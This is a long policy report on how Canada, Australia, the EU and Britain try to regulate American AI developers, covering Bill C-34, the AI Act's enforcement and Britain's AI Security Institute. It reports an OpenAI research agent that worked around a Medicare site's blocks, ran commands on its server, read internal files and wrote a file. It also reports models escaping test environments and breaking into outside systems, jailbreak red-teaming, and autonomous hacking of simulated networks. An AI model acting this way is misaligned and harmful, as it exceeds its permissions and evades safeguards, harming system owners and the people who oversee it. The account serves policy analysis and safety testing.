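Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. The bill is best known for its proposal to bar children under 16 from social media accounts, but it would also regulate chatbots. The law firm Osler expects it to be among the first Canadian laws to place safety duties directly on companies that run chatbots (*Bill C-34 at a glance*, 2026).

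If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence, poses as a human or a licensed professional, or manipulates users into an emotional attachment that cuts them off from other people. A new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could impose penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater. For offences such as defying the commission or making false statements to it, a court could impose up to 5 per cent or C$20 million.

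On the issue that caused the outcry, the bill requires less than OpenAI has promised, because it does not make a company report a dangerous user to the police. According to Osler, a company must publish its criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and statistics on how often it has done so. A company with no criteria could therefore say so and still comply with that part of the law. The commission would issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

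Publication would still be useful. OpenAI made its February commitments only in a letter, and Ottawa has no way to check whether the company is keeping them. Under the bill, the company would have to describe its practice in a formal plan and could be fined for lying about it. Competitors that made no promises in February would have to publish their own practices too.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province had sought, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). After the *Mother Jones* report, she asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that somebody is accountable when AI is involved in a crime, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The Canadian Civil Liberties Association,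 by contrast, told legislators that companies keen to avoid fines might suppress lawful speech, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026).

The bill also repeats the fault that critics found in AIDA by leaving details to future regulations, including even how many users a chatbot would need before the law applied to it. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose value depends on details still to come. The law professor Michael Geist is harsher in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), complaining that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to regulations. He also objects that one member of parliament defended this by saying a complete bill would run to 1,500 pages.

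Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a new law. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), by 5 December a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year. C-34 is much more likely to pass than AIDA was because the Liberals have a majority. For now, ten months after the shooting, Canada still has only promises from OpenAI.

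### The Medicare breach

Australia's dispute with OpenAI began with a routine research task in June 2026, when OpenAI researchers asked an unreleased AI agent to look into public spending on medicine. An AI agent is a system that carries out many-step tasks on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. The researchers' agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament.

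The agent first tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency and failed. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it moved to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The site repeatedly blocked the agent, which looked for ways around the blocks. It found that the server would carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page without requiring a password. It then read parts of the site's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server.

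The damage was slight. The site held spending statistics rather than patients' records, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen personal information or kept its access. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the system had not been compromised in any way, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The second claim was too strong, because an outsider who can run instructions on a server and write files to it has compromised it. A more dangerous agent, or a criminal who found the same flaw, could have done more damage.

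Australians were angrier about OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident than about the incident itself. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs, but did not tell Services Australia, which runs the site, until 10 September. It sent an email about a "security vulnerability" to an address where the public reports security flaws. Information Age found that staff first noticed the email a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

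Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September. He said he had told Altman that the company had taken "way too long" and that its use of a public mailbox was unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He also set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such incidents, consider new laws and find out whether anyone had committed an offence.

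On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the taskforce's recommendations. The recommendation on reporting is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents compulsory reporting as settled. Ministers also plan "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027.

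A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem. Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded what its agent had done, and at least 29 passed afterwards. If the law had required a report within three days of discovery, the Australian government would have known by mid-August instead of mid-September, but OpenAI could still have gone almost two months without noticing. To shorten that period, Australia would have to require developers to monitor their agents more closely during testing, most of which happens in the United States.

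Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to get in without permission, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. The taskforce therefore recommended looking at a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny. Australia already has one for bribery. A company can be guilty if someone working for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would let a court ask whether a developer had taken proper precautions, without having to decide what anyone intended.

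The Australian government also needed to improve its own performance. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written by the prime minister's department, has chapters on how agencies share information and on the government's own cyber security. These are the easiest parts of the problem to fix, because the government can make changes, such as ensuring that someone reads the mailbox, without help from American companies.

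### Was conduct towards local users easier to change?

OpenAI's letter to Solomon is the best evidence in these four cases that a middle power can change how an American company treats its citizens. The tax failed, AIDA never became law, and Australia has not yet passed a rule on testing agents. These cases might seem to show that companies give way on local conduct but resist demands about money and model development.

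OpenAI's case alone is weak evidence for the first half of that conclusion. The company's promises required little of it, it had already made the most important change, and it was facing lawsuits and terrible publicity. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s is stronger evidence because the law made companies give up users. The ban took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million, and the regulator reported a month later that platforms had restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

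Canada's Online News Act of 2023 is a clear counterexample. It required Google and Meta to pay Canadian publishers when news appeared on their services. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year, but Meta blocked news for its Canadian users and has avoided paying. News mattered less to Meta's business than to a search engine, so Meta had less to lose by blocking it. The rule's concern with local users cannot explain the different responses, because both companies faced the same rule.

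The cost to US companies explains the outcomes of these efforts better than the subject matter does. OpenAI could set up a police contact for the cost of a few salaries, and no American official had a reason to object. Canada's digital services tax would have cost American companies billions of dollars, so they had a reason to complain to the US government, and it had a reason to listen. Britain's experience suggests that a country less exposed to US retaliation can keep such a tax.

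Whether Canada and Australia can regulate how US firms develop models remains largely untested. AIDA's rules for general-purpose systems would have been a test, but Canadian politics ended the bill before any developer had to decide whether to comply. Australia may provide a test in 2027. The Australian case also shows that local conduct is hard to separate from model development, because the agent that broke into the Medicare site was a research model with no customers. It would not have been covered by Bill C-34, which applies only to chatbots that the public can use. A law that penalises harm done in Australia could apply to such a model without regulating how OpenAI trains it.

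Both governments also depended on OpenAI to tell them what had happened. Solomon learned about some of the alleged conversations from a magazine seven months after the shooting, and Albanese might never have heard of the breach if the company had not reviewed its own records. A government will struggle to judge whether a developer's concession is generous or small if it cannot see what the developer knows.

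Bill C-34 could revive the dispute over the digital services tax in another form. The tax took 3 per cent of a company's Canadian digital revenue, whereas the bill's maximum penalties and fines depend on worldwide revenue. A company that earns US$20 billion a year, with US$500 million of it in Canada, would have owed about US$15 million in tax. Under the bill, the commission could impose a penalty of up to US$600 million on the same company, and a court could fine it up to US$1 billion for an offence. Trump called the tax an attack on the United States even though it did not single out American companies. He may therefore object to the bill too, although the Government of Canada stresses that it would treat all services equally wherever they are based.

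## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Neither Canada nor Australia had a law that clearly required OpenAI to report the trouble its systems caused there. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents since August 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers that break the rules. The EU is also a market of about 450 million people, so it should have the best chance of any middle power to use legislation to change how American companies build their models.

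### What developers must do

The Act's basic duties apply to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, even if it has no office there. *Article 53* (European Commission) requires the company to keep records of how it trained and tested the model, and to give them to regulators on request. The company must also tell businesses that build products on the model enough about the model's abilities and limits to let those businesses meet their own legal duties. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A developer that releases an open-weight model under a free licence does not have to keep the records or provide the information to businesses, unless the model is in a higher tier for "systemic risk".

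That tier is for models whose abilities could cause large-scale harm. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model normally counts if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. This is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

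Developers in the higher tier have four more duties, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion. None of these duties has a set threshold for compliance, so a developer has to decide for itself how much risk reduction is enough, and the Commission can disagree later.

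The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company is still using for research or development and has not yet put on the market. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening laboratories, but the exclusion also leaves a large gap, because an AI agent can now do damage before it reaches the market, as the Medicare breach showed.

### The Code of Practice

Because the legal duties are general, 13 independent experts drew up a Code of Practice that turns them into specific steps. The Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to developers in the systemic-risk tier. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies have to convince the Commission in some other way.

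Most of the large American developers signed the Code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that don't sign the Code lose the legal certainty it offers. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the Code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, Alibaba and Moonshot, are not on the list either.

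Three of the five top frontier developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted the whole Code, and a fourth accepted only the chapter that matters most for dangerous abilities. The three had published their own safety policies before the Code existed, so signing committed them partly to things they were already doing. Meta did not sign, but the law binds it just as much, and it still operates in the European market.

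### Enforcement since August 2026

During the rules' first year, the Commission could not punish anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and restrict sales. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the European Commission broad powers to inspect models. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own staff have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the inspectors are testing. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence at first sight points to a breach. Otherwise, it opens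 proceedings, sends the company its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply before imposing any fine.

The Commission has few people to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it has a scientific panel of 60. But testing a frontier model in depth takes scarce skills as well as legal permission, and developers pay people with those skills much more.

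In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 if the system is part of a product that already has its own safety rules. The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force, and the Commission's powers over those models took effect on schedule.

The Commission used those powers within three weeks. On 24 August its AI Office, which enforces the model rules, sent developers its first formal questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative during the first year. Now it expected companies to have their documents ready, and it asked those in the systemic-risk tier extra questions.

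By then the office had two serious incidents to investigate. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

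On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told the developers to "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would work against a model that its developer hosts, but would do much less against an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

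According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been and what they had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

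By 6 December the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the EU as investigating both companies in October, but in early December the Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January.

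If the Commission goes ahead, the companies will probably argue that the Act does not cover research. Both incidents happened during testing, and legal experts doubt that the law applies there. The Commission could answer that the duty to assess systemic risks expressly includes risks from a model's development. That argument is stronger for a model that was already on sale when it escaped. For an unreleased model, the company can reply that it is not yet a general-purpose AI model under the law.

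It is hard to tell how much American pressure has slowed the Commission. Trump's 2025 threats over digital rules gave it a reason for caution, and Brussels has failed to win him over to a global agreement on AI, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk. Fear of retaliation would make the Commission move slowly, but so would ordinary care with a new law, four months after its powers began and with an unsettled legal question in its first big case. Washington would also find it awkward to call these inquiries an attack on American companies, since the FTC is investigating the same two.

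### When a company changes its product for everyone

The EU hopes its AI rules will spread to other countries without those countries having to pass laws. The law professor Anu Bradford called this kind of spread the "Brussels effect". A company selling in Europe must follow European rules there, and sometimes finds it cheaper to follow them everywhere.

A company facing the EU's rules has three choices. It can leave the European market, which makes sense if even the cheapest way of complying would cost more than the market is worth to it. It can comply only in Europe, if local changes are cheap. Or it can change its product worldwide, which it will do only if keeping a separate European version would cost more.

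Here is an example with invented figures. An American developer earns $800 million a year more profit by serving the EU than it would by using the same chips for customers elsewhere. The EU then requires a safeguard that makes the model refuse more requests. Adding it worldwide would cost the developer $150 million a year, mostly in sales lost to less cautious rivals. Building and running a separate European model would cost $250 million a year. The developer keeps $650 million of the extra profit with one model and $550 million with two, so it adds the safeguard everywhere. Customers in Canada then get the same protection as those in the EU, without any action by Canada.

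Suppose the developer's engineers then find that filtering European customers' requests would satisfy the rule for $60 million a year. The developer does best by complying only in Europe, where it keeps $740 million, and the hospital in Toronto gets no benefit. If the European business were worth only $50 million a year, even the filter would cost more than the business is worth, and the developer would leave Europe.

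A company could also stay and break the rule. If this developer's worldwide turnover is $40 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.2 billion. If the Commission has a 4 per cent chance each year of catching it and imposing the full amount, breaking the rule costs an average of $48 million a year, which is less than the filter. At 10 per cent, the average is $120 million, which is more than the filter. The 36 people in the evaluation unit may therefore matter more to the Brussels effect than the size of the maximum fine. This calculation leaves out companies' concerns about their reputations and about losing the market, which make open defiance less attractive.

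A company is more likely to delay a product in the EU than to leave for good. In 2024 Meta held back a version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. When that happens, the EU's rules hurt Europeans as well as the company, and the Commission has to take that into account when it threatens a ban.

### Can developers comply in Europe alone?

The example depends on how much a separate European version would cost, and Schwab and colleagues describe both sides of the disagreement among experts about this. Christoph argued in 2026 that AI rules will spread less easily than the EU's data protection law did. That law required companies to rebuild the systems that stored and processed people's data, and they then had little reason to keep systems with weaker protections for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers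 more documentation. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because reducing their risks may mean changing the model itself. This exception applies only if the EU sets its requirements early enough to shape how developers build the model.

Iradukunda had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that the Code of Practice becomes the worldwide standard for every company that signs it. Iradukunda's reasons were that the Code's safety measures all apply to the model rather than to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market would be expensive.

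Developers can confine some of their duties under the EU rules to Europe more easily than others. They can easily limit documents for regulators and business customers to Europe. But they publish the summary of training content, so a Canadian newspaper can use it to check whether a developer copied its articles. Security is almost impossible to limit to one region, because thieves could steal the same model weights from a data centre in Virginia or Dublin. A developer that tests a model for EU regulators also learns about dangers that exist everywhere, though it may not have to tell anyone else about them.

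Safeguards are the hardest case for Iradukunda's argument. Anthropic has already varied them by customer, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a company that can do that could vary them by country too. But if the EU required developers to remove weapon-making instructions from the training data, a company would need a second training run to offer a model trained on them. Because runs cost billions of dollars, it would almost certainly train one model for everybody.

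The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for security and for anything a developer has to decide during training. The Commission has not yet ordered a change of that kind. Even if developers' practices improve worldwide, the EU's rules may not be the cause, because California also has a law on frontier models and most of these companies are based there.

### What other middle powers have passed

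Countries that cannot count on a Brussels effect have to write their own rules. Schwab and colleagues examined what twenty jurisdictions had done by 30 July 2026. They include Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Kenya and the EU itself. The researchers searched official texts rather than summaries, using the same search terms for each jurisdiction. They looked for four kinds of provision: those on assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking developers' claims, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They usually counted one section of a law or document as one provision. Before recording that a jurisdiction had no provision of a given kind, they completed the search and asked an outside expert whether they had missed anything.

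Sixteen of the twenty had provisions of at least three kinds. But only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as guidance, strategies and proposals. Three-quarters of the binding laws and rules did not define general-purpose AI. The bans covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as they covered what a system can do, so a government usually has to wait for harm before it can act.

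Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, though Canada's abandoned bill would have come close. Several governments have set up bodies that test models, but almost none has the power to act on what it finds.

The 22 per cent figure is easy to misread because it is a share of everything the researchers counted, including national strategies that nobody meant to be binding. A government that publishes a long strategy therefore lowers the figure without weakening any law. France and Germany also have less need for national rules because the AI Act already applies there. The finding about evaluation duties is more reliable because it does not depend on how many documents a country publishes.

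Neither finding can show whether a rule has changed what a company does, because the study counts an enforced section the same as an ignored one. The study also leaves out voluntary commitments, so OpenAI's promise to set up contacts with Canadian police would not appear in it, although that promise probably changed more than many strategies have. To measure the effect of a rule, researchers would need to compare what developers did before and after it, and check whether they did the same in countries without one. The data Schwab and colleagues collected to map the rules would be a good place to start.

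### Has regulation from outside stopped working?

The policy writer Anton Leicht thinks middle powers have misjudged what such rules can achieve. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his 2026 essays, he considers the AI Act the leading attempt to regulate frontier AI from outside and believes it has faltered. The EU has repeatedly delayed it, and action against an American developer would be politically fragile. International agreements will not substitute for the Act, because the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. Earlier European technology rules spread partly because they attracted little political attention, and AI now attracts a great deal. Leicht concludes that using domestic rules to constrain frontier development was never very effective and has become counterproductive, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead.

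Part of Leicht's reasoning dates from 2025, when he argued in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* that middle powers control neither the chips nor the models, so their access depends on the policies of the great powers. The cut-off of June 2026 confirmed this. A government that could lose access to the best models has good reason to hesitate before fining the companies that make them.

His point about delay is weaker. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but not enforcement of its rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that matter here. The Commission has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for information several times. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that answering such requests would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Canada's ministers had no power to require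 answers when they summoned OpenAI to Ottawa.

In an open letter in November, supporters of the Act urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (Uuk). The signatories included three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They conceded that the Act has a serious weakness because its most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they said the EU needs the means to check those claims.

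Political attention to AI in the United States may also help the EU. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress. This has not yet produced results, and Trump is still president.

Schwab and colleagues accept that a middle power acting alone cannot write treaties that bind frontier developers. They argue that it can still close gaps in its own law without waiting for an international agreement, and that the published record is too thin to prove the sceptics right or wrong. Their finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate models supports this last point. If it is correct, this kind of regulation has been tried only once, and serious enforcement began four months ago.

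For now, Leicht's argument about development is the stronger one, because the Commission has obtained answers from American companies but has not made any of them change how they train or test a model. The expected investigations could change that. If the Commission can hold OpenAI and Anthropic responsible for what their models did during testing, the Act will cover the stage at which dangerous abilities first appear. But if the research exemption protects them, the EU will have to wait to act until a model goes on sale, when its developer has made most of the important decisions.

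## Britain's AI Security Institute and access through testing

Britain's AI Security Institute has about 100 staff and has tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before their release, but it cannot require any company to give it access. American developers give it early access largely because its staff are good at finding dangers that the developers have missed. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a frontier model but has few people to examine it.

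### How the institute began

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, at Downing Street. Sunak recalls that the pace of AI development had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In November 2023 he announced an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments could not regulate AI well until they understood it better.

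Ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In July 2026 the government decided to move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

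The AI Security Institute receives £66 million (about US$88 million) a year and has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Its budget is nearly nine times what its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive this year, but only about half of one per cent of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. Employees below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000, and The Star reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Others came from universities and the intelligence agencies.

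### Why developers let it in

Access depends on voluntary arrangements with each company, and the public knows little about their terms. *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* (Whittaker) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the British and American institutes in 2025 to strengthen the companies' safeguards. Google DeepMind gave the British institute early access to Gemini 3. When asked in Parliament in January 2026 whether other developers had done the same for their latest models, a minister said the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

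The developers get skilled testers at no charge, including some with knowledge of weapons or state hackers that a company could not easily acquire. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it had let the testers try prototypes of its safeguards before deploying them, and that their outside view had been "invaluable" in challenging its assumptions. A favourable government test may also reassure customers. A developer that refuses the institute access loses these benefits, which gives Britain some leverage, though less if American testers can provide most of them.

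In April 2026 the British institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test Anthropic's Mythos model for safety. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### What a test involves

Some tests measure how easily a user can get past a model's safeguards. The institute's "red team", which plays the attacker, asks for help with something dangerous and keeps trying after the model refuses. A technique that gets past the refusal is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any harmful request. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot at the time.

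Other tests measure what a model can do without restrictions. For cyberattacks, the institute starts with short tasks that each require one skill. Mythos Preview, the version tested in April, completed 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. But a real attack involves many steps across many computers, so the institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to break into. One called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts.

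The developer normally has to switch off a model's safeguards for tests of this kind, because otherwise testers might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Ordinary customers cannot get a model without its safeguards, so this is one of the most useful things the institute gets from its access.

### Testing Kimi K3

The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Moonshot, its Chinese developer, had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights for anyone to download by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July, which gave governments a few days' warning before the weights were due.

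The testers first used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in software that the Chrome browser relies on. A model scores higher the closer it gets to turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can take over the target. The best closed models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

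The gap was similar on The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. The average is better evidence than Kimi K3's one complete success in ten attempts, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

CAISI warns that the network had no active defenders and had been deliberately built with a way in. The closed models also ran without the safeguards their customers face, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For an ordinary criminal, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models may therefore be smaller than the gap in their scores.

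### Breaking into a better-defended network

The institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network followed many of the usual recommendations for cyber defence, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

When the institute first tried OpenAI's newer models on its cyber test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute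 had not seen before in its ranges.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards were off in this test too. A company with alert defenders would be harder to break into, and a customer using the public version would first have to get past its safeguards. Still, the model succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is unlikely to be luck, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the network was not simply easy.

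The results, published on 1 December, also show how hard it is for the institute to keep up. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected Zero Energy to last "a lot longer". The institute now needs a harder network to distinguish between the strongest models, and a developer can release several new ones in five months.

### What has the testing changed?

There is good evidence that the institute's findings have changed safeguards. In its account of the collaboration, Anthropic wrote that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak, and that it had restructured its safeguards to deal with the underlying weakness instead of blocking that one method. OpenAI reported in 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. A British minister told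 Parliament in March 2026 that, before releasing their models, developers had fixed many of the vulnerabilities the institute found, according to Parallel Parliament. The companies and the minister benefit from presenting the arrangement as a success, but the companies described specific changes.

Releases that the institute stopped or delayed are much harder to find. It tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch on 9 June. That day Xander Davies, the head of its red team, wrote that his team had got harmful answers from Fable 5 within hours of gaining access and had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a member of the House of Lords complained that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and the minister did not dispute this.

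SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) could not establish whether the British findings contributed to the June export order. The *Wall Street Journal* traced the order to a phone call in which Amazon's chief executive warned the US Treasury secretary. British testers and Amazon had similar concerns about the same model, but only Amazon's are known to have led to action, because Amazon took them to a government that could stop Anthropic.

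Early testing can help Britain even when it does not lead to changes in a model. After testing Mythos, the institute worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British companies and regulators on their defences. Once Britain knew what the model could do, it could give this advice without Anthropic's agreement. Countries without early access have to wait for published results, and The Star reports that the institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

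### The June cut-off and Mythos 5.1

Britain has not said publicly whether the institute kept access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the June cut-off, but it probably lost access like everyone else. Even parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5, according to Defense One (2026), although the agency may have kept an earlier version under a previous arrangement. The British institute could have had a similar arrangement. When peers asked about the cut-off on 16 June, the minister spoke of the tests before launch and said the models were unavailable worldwide.

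The institute suffered a clearer setback when Anthropic decided not to give it access to Mythos 5.1 before the model's September release. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. According to the *Financial Times*, no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The Next Web reports that British officials feared American companies were becoming more protectionist, in line with the Trump administration.

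Anthropic received some bad publicity for excluding the British institute, but the Cabinet Office did not criticise the company and said that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more capacity than CAISI. The institute may therefore find dangers that CAISI misses, but Anthropic was evidently willing to do without its help for one release.

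Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that any British AI strategy that relies on the AI Security Institute beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. OpenAI's conduct since then gives some reason to doubt this. It had supplied GPT-6 Astra to the AI Security Institute before the model's public release in August, and it let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before launching it later that month. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed cooperation. The December results covered only OpenAI's models, and *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) said that the institute expected to test other developers' models.

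Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, thinks an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and wants governments to make independent testing compulsory. In the June debate, a peer asked for a law that would let the institute delay or prevent a dangerous model's launch in Britain. The minister preferred to leave regulation to each sector's existing regulator.

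A legal duty to submit models for testing would help if a developer wanted to sell in Britain but refused a test. It would help less if the developer was willing to launch elsewhere first, and it could not override an American export order. If the law also let testers block a release over weaknesses they found, companies that now show them unfinished safeguards might share only what was required. Parliament could reduce that risk by giving a separate regulator the power to block releases, but the regulator would still need the institute's findings.

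### Canada and the other institutes

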